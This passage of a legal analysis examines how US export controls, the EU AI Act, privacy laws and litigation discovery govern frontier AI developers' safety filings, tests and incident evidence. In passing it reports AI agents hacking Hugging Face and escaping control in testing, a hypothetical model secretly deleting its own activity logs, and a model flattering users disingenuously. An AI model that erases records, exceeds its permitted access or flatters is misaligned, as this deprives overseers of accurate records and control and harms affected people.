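The export order explains only a small part of this delay. Anthropic had not given the EU access in May, before the order was issued, and ENISA got access about ten weeks after the order ended. OpenAI's offer shows that US law generally left developers free to share powerful models with European authorities, though OpenAI had not received an order like the one Anthropic received.

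Anthropic gave ENISA access by agreement, not under Article 92. ENISA helps Europe defend itself against cyberattacks and does not enforce the AI Act. The case therefore shows how the companies behave when they have a choice, but not how they would respond to a binding demand.

### Why the two commands did not bind at the same time

The American order and the AI Office's power to compel access were never in force at the same time. Until the order ended on 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to give the office access. The office could not compel access, or fine Anthropic for refusing it, until 2 August.

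Anthropic already had other duties under the AI Act while the order was in force, including evaluating its models and reducing systemic risks. The order made this work harder, because foreign employees could not use the models without a licence. But American employees still could, so Anthropic could continue its evaluations while obeying the order.

The office's later actions did not create a conflict either. The formal requests it sent in August, and those to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks, were for information rather than direct access to a model. By then, no known export order prevented the recipients from answering.

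### Could a developer obey both commands?

Next time, the US and EU requirements might apply at the same time. Suppose that in March 2027 the Commerce Department sends the imagined company a letter like the one Anthropic received. A week later, the AI Office formally requests API access for its own officials and gives the company until 1 April to provide it.

| Option | Does the American order allow it? | Would it satisfy the AI Office's request? |
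|---|---|---|
| A licence covering the EU officials | Yes, if the Commerce Department grants one | Yes |
| EU officials test the model in San Francisco | No, unless they have a licence | Probably |
| An independent American laboratory tests it and reports the results | Probably | Only if the office appoints the laboratory or accepts its work |
| Documents and existing test results | Mostly | Only if the office drops or narrows its request |
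| Withdrawal from the EU market | Yes | Not necessarily |

#### A licence

The simplest solution is a licence, because the June order required permission for access rather than banning it outright. Lutnick exempted the first organisations after two weeks of intensive talks, which shows that the department can move quickly. The company should apply at once and ask the AI Office for more time if necessary.

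The company could not count on getting a licence, though. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick had to ask what criteria he would use, how long a decision would take and who would make it. If the department refused or had not decided by 1 April, the company would need another option.

#### Testing in the United States

Bringing EU officials to San Francisco would not get around the order, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. Giving them access on American soil could also count as a deemed export, even if they had no phones with them and took no files home.

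Having an American laboratory test the model could solve the problem. Article 92 lets the AI Office appoint outside experts, and the Act's criteria are expertise and independence, not nationality. The June order did not cover US citizens or permanent residents, so a German researcher with US permanent residence could also have done the tests. The safest arrangement would be for an independent American organisation to run the model and send only its findings to the Commission. An American employed directly by the Commission might not be enough, because export law can also treat a foreign body as a foreign person.

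The laboratory would still need to be careful about what it sent. A table of success rates should cause little difficulty, but working attack code might count as controlled technology. The laboratory could describe the code without including it.

#### Documents instead of access

The June order covered the models and did not mention test reports about them. The company could therefore give the AI Office most of its safety records, subject to any separate limits on personal data or secrets. Detailed design information might need its own export check, because information needed to build or use a controlled item can itself count as "technology" under export controls.

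Good documents could also prevent a request for access, because the office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It has more freedom when it investigates a systemic risk. But once the office has formally requested access, the company cannot decide by itself that documents are enough.

#### Withdrawal from Europe

Leaving the EU would not count as a way to comply, for the reasons courts have given in cases about companies that could have stopped selling a product. Leaving also might not end the dispute, because the office could still investigate how the company behaved while its model was on the European market.

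The June order also complicates this option because it prevented Anthropic from serving European customers. A similar order would force the imagined company to stop selling the model in Europe before anyone asked to test it. The AI Office might then have less reason to examine the model, and the company could hardly complain that the EU demand had kept it out of the market.

### The most likely form of a genuine conflict

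A narrower American order could cause more trouble than the sweeping one of June. Suppose the Commerce Department lets Europeans use the public version of a model but requires a licence for the version without safeguards. The company stays in the EU market, and the AI Office wants the version without safeguards because testers need it to find the worst the model can do.

If the department refused a licence and the AI Office insisted that its own officials do the testing, the company could not obey both. In the set model, P(US) ∩ P(EU) would be empty. If either authority accepted an American laboratory's results as a substitute, the laws would diverge but not conflict. Whether they conflict therefore depends on what the two regulators decide as well as on what the laws say.

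The company would probably obey the American order, because its staff and servers are in the United States and a breach could lead to criminal penalties. It could then ask the Commission for a lower fine or none. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider proportionality when setting a fine, and the company's case would be stronger if it had applied for a licence, warned the office promptly and offered an American laboratory. The EU blocking statute would not protect the company, because the statute's annex does not list general American export controls.

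A request for source code or weights would be harder to resolve than one for API access. The company could no longer argue that it was keeping the technology in the United States, and US export law covers transfers of code and weights more clearly than it covers API access. The AI Office can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for API access first and explaining why it needs anything more.

### What the two governments say

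The European Commission objected to how the American order treated allies. Regnier said emergency measures should not be "discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. He accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but called these a shared challenge. The Commission also saw the episode as a reason for Europe to depend less on American technology.

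A European commentator made this criticism more sharply in IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order sorted people by nationality rather than threat. The order did not cover an American cybercriminal but required a licence for a French security researcher. This is a fair objection to the order's design, though the deemed-export rule has long been based on nationality.

The American government described the order as a response to Anthropic's conduct, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the reported weakness (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks called the controls a reluctant last resort. On this view, a government that learns of a dangerous flaw cannot wait for a new law or a long consultation. This argument is stronger for a quick temporary order than for one that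 also excludes allied regulators.

These positions leave room for a practical settlement that would not require either side to give up its law. The Commerce Department could name the AI Office and its appointed experts in advance as approved users, as it named American organisations in June. In return, the AI Office could agree to test the most dangerous versions of a model on secure American systems. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes before they escalate.

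### Export controls in other countries

Another country's export law could put its own developers in a similar position, depending on what it restricted. Suppose China required a licence to run a restricted model on computers abroad or to send the model's source code abroad, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, app or API.

If the AI Office then asked a Chinese company for API access, the company could agree without a licence. If the office asked for source code, or for a copy of the model to run on its own computers, the company would need permission from Beijing.

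Even then, an open model would cause little difficulty, because the AI Office could download its weights without asking the developer. A closed Chinese model that Europeans use through an app would be harder. The office could test it through an API, but if it also needed the source code and China refused a licence to export it, the developer would face contradictory orders.

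## Do data protection and secrecy laws limit what regulators abroad may receive?

Privacy and secrecy laws restrict some of what a developer may send to a regulator abroad. They rarely stop the developer from filing an incident report, because a report can describe what the model did without including any user's name or words. They matter more when the regulator asks for the evidence behind the report, which may include users' conversations with the model, account records and internet addresses, engineers' names, details of the company's security, and secrets belonging to customers or victims.

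| Law | What it protects | Effect on disclosure abroad | Usual way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 44 to 49 | Personal data covered by EU law | Conditions it, and can slow it | Meet the transfer rules or remove the personal data |
| US Stored Communications Act | Users' communications held by certain providers | Forbids it, with exceptions | Get consent or send evidence without users' content |
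| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Data stored in mainland China | Forbids it without official approval | Get approval or use data stored elsewhere |
| Rules on classified information | Results of classified government tests | Forbid it without authorisation | Send unclassified results |

### European personal data in American hands

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's demand for personal data has legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.

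Article 48 GDPR may allow a company to answer a foreign authority's demand for personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) set out a two-step test, under which the company needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending them outside the EU. The foreign demand itself provides neither. Where a treaty covers only cooperation between governments, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the national authority, which slows disclosure.

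California's reporting duty does not give a company a legal basis for disclosing personal data, because under the GDPR a "legal obligation" must come from EU or national law. In an emergency, the company might rely on the need to protect someone's life. Otherwise, the European Data Protection Board accepts a company's legitimate interests as a basis only in exceptional cases. An important public interest could justify the transfer itself, but the board interprets that exception narrowly and mainly for occasional transfers. A single disclosure after a serious incident might qualify, but a monthly delivery of user logs would not.

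Whether Article 48 applies also depends on which office receives the demand. It does not apply if Cal OES writes to the imagined company's headquarters in San Francisco, even if headquarters has to get the data from a subsidiary in Dublin. The subsidiary must still follow the GDPR's transfer rules when it sends the data to headquarters. Headquarters may have to follow those rules too before it passes the data to Cal OES, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

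Disclosure to the AI Office is easier. The GDPR's export rules are not an obstacle because the data stay in the EU or enter it, and a binding request under the AI Act can provide the legal basis for the disclosure.

### American users' conversations

With some exceptions, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications. TLPC's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), from a University of Colorado law clinic, argues that the Act has long worked as a blocking statute.

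Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, but Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it protects both prompts and a model's replies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. A federal agent also cited the Act when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied standard wording.

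In a 2024 murder case, the California Court of Appeal read the Act more narrowly, holding that it did not cover Meta and Snap because they could access and use customers' data for their own business purposes. The same reasoning could exclude an AI developer that trains on users' chats. But the case went on to the California Supreme Court, and a state court's reading of a federal statute does not bind federal courts. The imagined company should therefore assume that the Act applies.

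The Act treats American and foreign authorities differently. The U.S. Code's *§ 2702* lets a provider disclose communications to a "governmental entity" in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The term covers only federal, state and local bodies in the United States, so the company could use this exception to disclose communications to Cal OES but not to the AI Office.

For customer records such as names and internet addresses, however, the Act restricts providers from voluntarily giving the records to American authorities but lets them give the records to anyone else, including a foreign regulator. The Congressional Research Service (2022) notes the Justice Department's view that providers can also give American authorities aggregate, de-identified data without any content.

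A foreign government can also obtain communications under an executive agreement with the United States, but these agreements cover only orders about serious crime, so they would not help the AI Office with an ordinary request. In findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018), Congress recognised that foreign governments may order companies to produce data that American law prohibits them from disclosing, and that the United States may order them to produce data that foreign law prohibits them from disclosing.

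Many incident logs fall outside the Act because it protects only communications that pass through a service offered to the public. For example, the Act probably did not protect the logs of what OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face, because this happened during an internal test.

### Data in China and classified test results

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in the mainland to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The Chinese term for law enforcement can include administrative regulators, so a developer should assume it covers the AI Office. The rule applies to ordinary test logs as well as personal data, so removing names does not exempt the data.

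The rule only delays disclosure if Chinese authorities approve it, but if they refuse and the AI Office still demands data that exist only in China, the developer faces a genuine conflict. The imagined company can avoid the conflict by keeping its incident records elsewhere, though a developer based in China may not have that option.

Classified results raise a similar problem. Suppose an American agency tests whether the company's model could help someone build a nuclear weapon and classifies the results. Company staff with security clearance may know the results, but they could commit a crime by sending them to the EU's AI Office. The Code's national-security exception lets the company leave the results out of its model report. The company could also run its own unclassified tests and report those results, which might be less informative but would mean the AI Office did not have to rely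 on the company's word alone.

### The same logs for Cal OES and the AI Office

In March 2027, the imagined company discovers that its model has been secretly deleting parts of its activity record while working for customers. The evidence includes 400 conversations. The company stores 300 of them, all with American users, in Oregon, and its Dublin subsidiary stores 100 with European users. Cal OES and the AI Office both ask for the logs.

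The company can decline Cal OES's request for the logs because SB 53 requires only a short incident report, but a formal request from the AI Office is binding.

| Part of the logs | To Cal OES? | To the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| American users' conversations | Usually only with consent, a warrant or an emergency | Usually only with consent |
| European users' conversations | The same, and the company must also meet the GDPR's conditions | The GDPR allows what a binding request requires, but the American Act may still apply |
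| Account names and internet addresses | American law restricts this, and the GDPR also protects European users | Generally yes |
| Record of how the model altered its own logs | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers' names | Job titles are usually enough | Job titles are usually enough |
| Security details | Yes, marked as confidential | Yes, marked as confidential |
| Customers' trade secrets | Remove them unless they are essential | Remove them unless they are essential |

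Redaction solves most of the GDPR problem. The company can delete names, addresses and other identifying details that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour. If the regulator needs to know which conversations came from the same person, the company can replace each name with a code. But coded data are still personal data for a company that keeps the key, and a user may have identified herself in the conversation by mentioning her employer or an illness.

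Neither technique solves the problem under the Stored Communications Act. A conversation is still a communication after the company removes the user's name. A summary can also be risky, because the legal definition of "contents" includes information about a communication's substance or meaning. The company should therefore summarise what the model did rather than what users asked. For example, it could report that the model deleted log entries in 400 conversations, usually after a tool failed, and give the date and length of each deletion.

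A regulator may reasonably want more than the company's summary. Engineers could try to reproduce the behaviour with prompts they write themselves and send both offices the full transcripts, which would contain no customer's words. The AI Office could also test the model directly.

If the AI Office still insisted on the original American conversations, the company could ask the 300 users for consent. It could also argue that it was the intended recipient of their prompts and can consent itself, but relying on that argument alone would be risky. If some users refused and no exception applied, the company could not obey both laws. Such a genuine conflict is unlikely, because *Article 78* of the EU AI Act allows authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary, and the AI Office would struggle to show that it needed users' exact words if it could reproduce the behaviour without them.

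### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

The Code sets a five-year minimum for keeping incident documentation. The Illinois General Assembly sets a longer period for the unredacted audit report, which a large developer must keep for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs and gives people a right to request erasure.

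These duties are mostly compatible. Suppose a user in Paris asks the company in June 2027 to erase all her data, including one of the 400 conversations. The right to erasure has an exception for data that a company must keep under EU or national law, and the AI Act requires developers to document serious incidents. If the deletions count as a serious incident, the company can keep the data it needs for that record and erase the rest. If they don't, it needs another reason to keep the conversation, such as defending itself against a legal claim.

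American retention duties do not qualify for the exception for legal obligations. But they cover documents such as audit reports and the unredacted versions of published frameworks, which need to contain little of users' personal data, so the company can leave that data out from the start.

A developer cannot keep every conversation for five years in case a regulator asks. The European Data Protection Board rejects storing data in case law enforcement needs it, when that storage is unrelated to the company's own activities. A developer does need some logs for its own purposes, to find faults in its models, but that need weakens with time.

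Early deletion could destroy evidence of an incident that nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for two months, so a developer that erased all its logs after 30 days would lose the earliest records of a similar incident. The developer can reduce this risk by separating its logs, for example by deleting conversation text after 30 days but keeping records of the model's own actions, without users' details, for a year or more.

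EU rules can also prevent a record from being created. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to make a developer switch off logging that could track the Commission's tests. If the model did something dangerous during a test, the developer might have no record to investigate, so it should ask the Commission in advance to keep one.

### What regulators may do with a filing

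| | AI Office | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive incident reports from the regulator | EU authorities, and foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | Legislature, Governor, federal government and state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, Governor, federal government and state agencies |
| Can it pass on internal-use summaries? | Not a separate filing | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
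| How it treats trade secrets and security when sharing | Must protect them | Must "strongly consider" the risks | May consider the risks | Must "strongly consider" the risks |

Article 78 requires EU officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and to delete data they no longer need. But once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can ask a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted version, and may treat the material as non-confidential if the company does not respond. It can also disclose a secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a chance to object.

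A company's documents could also become evidence against a competitor. The competitor's outside lawyers and technical experts could then normally read the unredacted documents but not show them to the competitor. A company that supplies documents voluntarily is treated as agreeing to this access. If the Commission opened proceedings, this rule could matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both volunteered documents about the hacks of summer 2026.

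All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that its offices receive. The public will instead receive anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting with an annual report due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Readers may still be able to identify the company involved, since few companies train frontier models and one serious incident could be easy to recognise.

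The New York State Senate extended its public-records exemption to reports that DIGIT sends to other government bodies. But New York's public-records law does not bind an agency in Texas or Washington, so the secrecy of a report sent out of state depends mainly on the recipient's law and any promise the recipient has made. A court may also be able to order disclosure of a report that is exempt from public-records requests.

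### Could a developer file once and let regulators share the report?

Regulators can already share some reports, but that does not replace the developer's own filings. A developer that sent nothing to Cal OES or the two Illinois offices would still be in breach even if DIGIT forwarded a report to them. A single filing would be enough only if the other laws accepted it as compliance.

The state laws also differ in whom regulators may share reports with. New York's is broad enough to include offices in other states and perhaps abroad. California's and Illinois's name the federal government and state agencies. "State agencies" most naturally means the state's own agencies, so neither law clearly allows its regulator to send a report to regulators in New York or Brussels.

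The AI Office could send confidential information to American regulators under Article 78(5), but only if the EU or its member states have a confidentiality arrangement with the United States that guarantees adequate protection. For Cal OES to receive the information, the arrangement would probably have to cover state offices as well as federal ones. California's public-records exemption protects incident reports submitted to Cal OES under SB 53, but it might not protect a copy sent by the AI Office. The state might need to rely on another exemption or amend its law.

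Arnold and Llerena favour more sharing, as long as the information stays confidential. They argue that most of a report's burden on the developer comes from writing it, and that the federal government is better placed than a state agency to act on national security risks. They find it confusing that some states restrict sharing internal-use assessments, which may be the best source of information about unreleased models.

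The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less information if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The members' own agreement of March 2025 allows recipients to use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes.

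Regulators could borrow that idea for voluntary warnings and near misses, but it suits mandatory reports less well, because a rule against using shared reports for enforcement would protect the developers that had concealed the most. If a developer told the AI Office about a deadly loss of control but hid it from California, Cal OES should be able to act on what the AI Office shared.

For now, the imagined company should send its core account to every office that requires one. It could also give each regulator written permission to discuss the report with the others. This would remove the company's own objection to sharing its trade secrets, but the regulators would still need legal authority to share them. The company also could not consent for its users, staff or customers.

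## Can safety documents written for regulators be used in lawsuits?

They usually can. A public-records exemption stops outsiders from getting a filing from the regulator, but someone who sues the developer can ask the developer for its own copy. American law protects confidential communications with lawyers and documents prepared for litigation, but most safety records are neither. Reporting duties therefore often require a developer to produce documents that could hurt its defence in court.

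### What the lawsuits of 2026 have used

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). He wants an injunction and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces.

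One of the most damaging allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also criticizes OpenAI for answering the office's 29 September subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. What a developer tells state investigators can therefore appear in a public complaint within weeks.

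Documents written for investors can be used in the same way. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint quotes a securities filing from the same week in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to warn investors of serious risks, so Anthropic could not simply have left the subject out.

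Other plaintiffs have started with companies' public statements. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June, claimed personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleaded the rest "upon information and belief". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a ChatGPT user, quotes OpenAI's later admission that its GPT-4o model had leaned towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

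Internal records could matter most in a legal nonprofit's September suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The suit relies on a computer crime law that covers people who act "knowingly", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also cites a California statute, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI's knowledge is therefore likely to be a central question. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's claim that the company knew its agents were out of control, which internal memos could prove or refute.

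### Discovery, privilege and work product

A plaintiff gets such memos through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant documents. In federal court, discovery covers any relevant material that is not privileged, if the request is proportionate to the case. California's state courts, where Bonta and the nonprofits sued, have a similarly broad rule. A judge can limit who sees the documents, so handing them over does not automatically make them public.

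Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the facts in them. An engineer who told a lawyer that a model had failed a safety test must still answer a plaintiff's question about the test.

Work-product protection covers documents prepared because of an actual or likely lawsuit. It is weaker because an opponent may still obtain the factual parts if they badly need them and cannot get the same information elsewhere.

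#### The Capital One report

In July 2019, the American bank Capital One confirmed a data breach. It hired a law firm, which had the security company Mandiant investigate and report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*).

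The bank had clearly expected to be sued when Mandiant started work. But it also had to show that Mandiant would not have written much the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and it failed to do so. It already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services, and had paid for them from a budget for "business critical" expenses. It had also sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The judge treated this as evidence that the bank needed the report for business and regulatory reasons, and left open whether sharing it would have ended any protection.

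Most frontier AI filings would fail the same test more clearly, because a law or the Code of Practice requires developers to write model reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports whether or not anyone sues.

#### The Kellogg Brown & Root investigation

A 2014 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, is more helpful to developers. A former employee accused the military contractor of defrauding the government and asked for the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered disclosure because federal rules and company policy had required the investigation. The appeals court reversed, holding that attorney-client privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation, as quoted in WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney-Client Privilege*. WilmerHale,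 which had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling a major victory for corporate counsel.

The two rulings are compatible because they concern different protections. The privilege covers what employees tell company lawyers in confidence during an internal investigation, a rule that *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (Wilkins, 2015) restated when the same dispute returned to the court. If engineers explain a loss of control to the developer's lawyers, their answers could be privileged even though the Code requires the developer to investigate. The report the developer then sends to the AI Office would not be privileged, because the developer wrote it for a regulator.

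Developers in California should not rely too heavily on the Washington test. The federal appeals court for the western states looks for the "primary purpose" of a communication and has not decided whether to adopt Washington's more generous version. California's state courts look at the dominant purpose of the lawyer-client relationship.

### Does giving a document to one authority expose it to everyone?

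A company that shows privileged material to the government risks losing the privilege against everyone else, including people suing it for damages. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) calls this an apparent "no-win dilemma", because refusing to cooperate with the government also has drawbacks.

In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), the federal appeals court in St Louis held that a company could give a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from private plaintiffs, a rule known as selective waiver. The judges feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

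The western court rejected that rule in a dispute over the rights to Superman, after nine other federal appeals courts had done the same. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and film producer, had asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft of documents from his files. The prosecutors subpoenaed the documents and promised not to give them to private parties unless the law or a court required it. Toberoff handed over everything without redactions, and D.C. Comics, which was suing him, demanded the same documents.

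O'Scannlain (2012), writing for the court in *In re Pacific Pictures*, held that Toberoff had waived attorney-client privilege by giving documents to federal prosecutors. The prosecutors' promise to limit further disclosure did not preserve it. The privilege is meant to encourage people to be frank with their lawyers, whereas selective waiver, which would let them share documents with the government and still withhold them from others, only encourages cooperation with the government. O'Scannlain also noted that Congress had considered a general rule of selective waiver and declined to adopt one.

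#### Would a demand from the AI Office count as compulsion?

Involuntary disclosure does not automatically waive the privilege, but Toberoff's disclosure was voluntary even though he was subpoenaed. He had asked for the subpoena, was not threatened with contempt of court, and never tried to withhold the privileged material.

A developer that answers a formal request from the AI Office has a better argument for keeping privilege, because it did not invite the request and can be fined for refusing. It should still object first, offer a redacted version, and hand over the privileged passages only if the office insists. No American court appears to have decided whether those steps are enough to preserve privilege. A judge might say that the company should have challenged the demand in the EU's courts before complying. Any privileged passages in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered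 after the summer's hacks would be much harder to protect.

State law in California may be more favorable to developers, because a person waives the privilege only by disclosing a communication "without coercion". The state's appeals courts have reached different results under this rule. In 2004, one held that a company had waived protection by sharing a report with federal authorities under a confidentiality agreement. In 2008, another found coercion where companies had cooperated under the threat of prosecution.

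#### In-house lawyers in the EU

The AI Office might not accept that a document is privileged. *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010) concerned two emails between a manager and the company's in-house competition lawyer, which officials had copied during an inspection. The lawyer was a member of the Dutch bar, but the Court of Justice held that the emails were not privileged because an employee is not independent enough of the company. Under an earlier ruling, the lawyer must also be entitled to practise in Europe. In a Commission competition case, neither the imagined company's general counsel nor its law firm in San Francisco would qualify.

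It is unclear whether *Akzo* applies under the AI Act, whose provisions on information requests do not mention legal privilege. The Commission could argue that *Akzo*'s limits on privilege apply because the Act also lets it demand documents and fine companies that refuse. A developer could answer that the Court has since based the confidentiality of legal advice on the right to privacy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies beyond competition law. That argument is strong for advice from independent lawyers but weak for advice from in-house lawyers, because the later rulings did not overturn *Akzo*. A developer would be wise to get its most sensitive advice on the AI Act from an outside lawyer qualified in Europe.

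### One memo and four readers

Three weeks before the imagined company launches its model in April 2027, a safety engineer tests whether the model can break into hospital networks. With its safeguards off, it takes over a simulated network in six of ten attempts. In a two-page memo to her manager, she reports the results, says she doubts the filters will hold, and says she would delay the launch. The company strengthens the filters and launches on time. In September, criminals get past the filters and use the model to shut down a hospital in Oakland, and the hospital sues.

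**The company's general counsel** reads the memo first, when the manager forwards it and asks whether the company may lawfully launch. In the United States, that question and her written analysis in reply are privileged. The memo is not, because the engineer would have written it anyway as part of normal testing. Copying a lawyer on it or stamping it "privileged" would not make it privileged.

In June, the AI Office formally requests internal assessments of the model's hacking ability. The company has to send the memo. If the request also covers the general counsel's analysis, the company should object and ask to remove the legal advice, though it may lose that argument under *Akzo*.

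Cal OES does not ask for the memo. The result may belong in the next internal-use summary, though, because engineers were using the model inside the company before launch. The company can report the six successes without attaching the memo or mentioning legal advice. But if it describes the filters as reliable and omits the engineer's doubts, a future plaintiff could compare the summary with the memo and point out the discrepancy.

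The hospital's lawyers ask for every pre-launch assessment and everything the company sent to regulators. They can also question the engineer under oath. Once the company expected a lawsuit, it could not lawfully delete the memo.

| Document | AI Office | Cal OES | Hospital's lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's memo and test logs | On request | Not required | Yes |
| General counsel's analysis | Perhaps, if *Akzo* applies | Not required | No, unless the company waived the privilege |
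| Model report under the Code | Yes | Not required | Probably |
| Internal-use summary | On request | Yes | Yes |

The company could still win the case despite the memo. If the engineer or a colleague tested the stronger filters and recorded that they stopped 98 of 100 attacks, the file contains both the warning and a reasoned answer to it. A file with only the warning would suggest that the company ignored it. Replying to safety concerns in writing therefore protects the company better than discouraging people from raising them.

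### Evidence held on the other side of the Atlantic

An American court could order the company to give the hospital the memo even if it were kept in Dublin. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), Americans injured in the crash of a French-built aircraft wanted documents held in France. The manufacturers argued that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for requesting evidence through foreign authorities, and that French law forbade any other route. The US Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the French law did not prevent an American judge from ordering disclosure. Judges should weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it can be obtained another way, and the interests of both countries. If European law prohibited the disclosure and the judge ordered it anyway, the company would face a genuine conflict.

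The same respect for foreign interests may partly protect documents written specially for the Commission. In 2007, a federal court in California refused to make a chemical company hand over its communications with the Commission about leniency in a cartel case. A developer could cite that ruling to resist producing its model report or its answers to the AI Office. The ruling would not protect the engineer's memo, because the company wrote it for its own purposes.

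American courts can also order the disclosure of evidence for use before a foreign tribunal. An interested person can request this under Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the chipmaker AMD sought documents from its rival Intel to support a complaint it had made to the European Commission. The Supreme Court held that the Commission could count as a tribunal, but that judges are free to refuse such requests. The trial court then refused AMD's request, after the Commission had said it did not want the help. A French patient suing in Paris could use the same law to ask for the memo, but not for the privileged analysis.

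The EU's new Product Liability Directive may soon make it easier for claimants to get evidence from AI developers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. American discovery lets plaintiffs search much more widely, but a developer would still risk a great deal by refusing a European court's order. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a patient injured in a European hospital could use it, but the hospital could not.

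### Does exposure make risk assessments less candid?

Companies argue that people write less honestly when a jury may read their words. An engineer who fears being quoted in court may phone her manager instead of writing a memo, or describe a serious danger as an "area for further study". Capital One made a similar argument, warning that companies would stop keeping security firms on retainer or hire unfamiliar ones after each breach. The court answered that companies could protect a report by using a separate contract, a separate team or a different firm.

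In *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020), dated the day after the ruling, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told clients that several steps might strengthen their claim to protection in future cases.

There is good evidence that efforts to keep documents out of lawsuits can damage safety work. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. It reports that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who could read the findings, and sometimes forbade a written report. If an AI developer handled a loss of control in this way, its engineers could lack the information they needed to prevent another.

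The risk that documents will be used in lawsuits will not necessarily stop companies from investigating or cooperating. In *Pacific Pictures*, the court said the fears behind *Diversified* had "proven unjustified", since companies kept hiring outside investigators and helping the government without selective waiver. Frontier developers also have less freedom than Capital One to write nothing down. The Code specifies much of what a model report must contain, and leaving out the worst results could itself break the law.

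The case for access is that outsiders often have no other way to find out what a developer knew. The hospital in Oakland can prove that criminals used the model, but only the company's records can show that the company expected the filters to fail. Law professor Gabriel Weil and Andrew Macurdy, a New Jersey legislator, want developers to be liable for harm their AI causes because developers have the expertise to prevent that harm and will use it if their profits are at stake. When liability depends on what a company knew or how careful it was, that incentive works only if injured people can get the evidence. Under the stricter rule Weil has helped draft, a developer could be liable no matter how careful it was, so internal memos would matter less.

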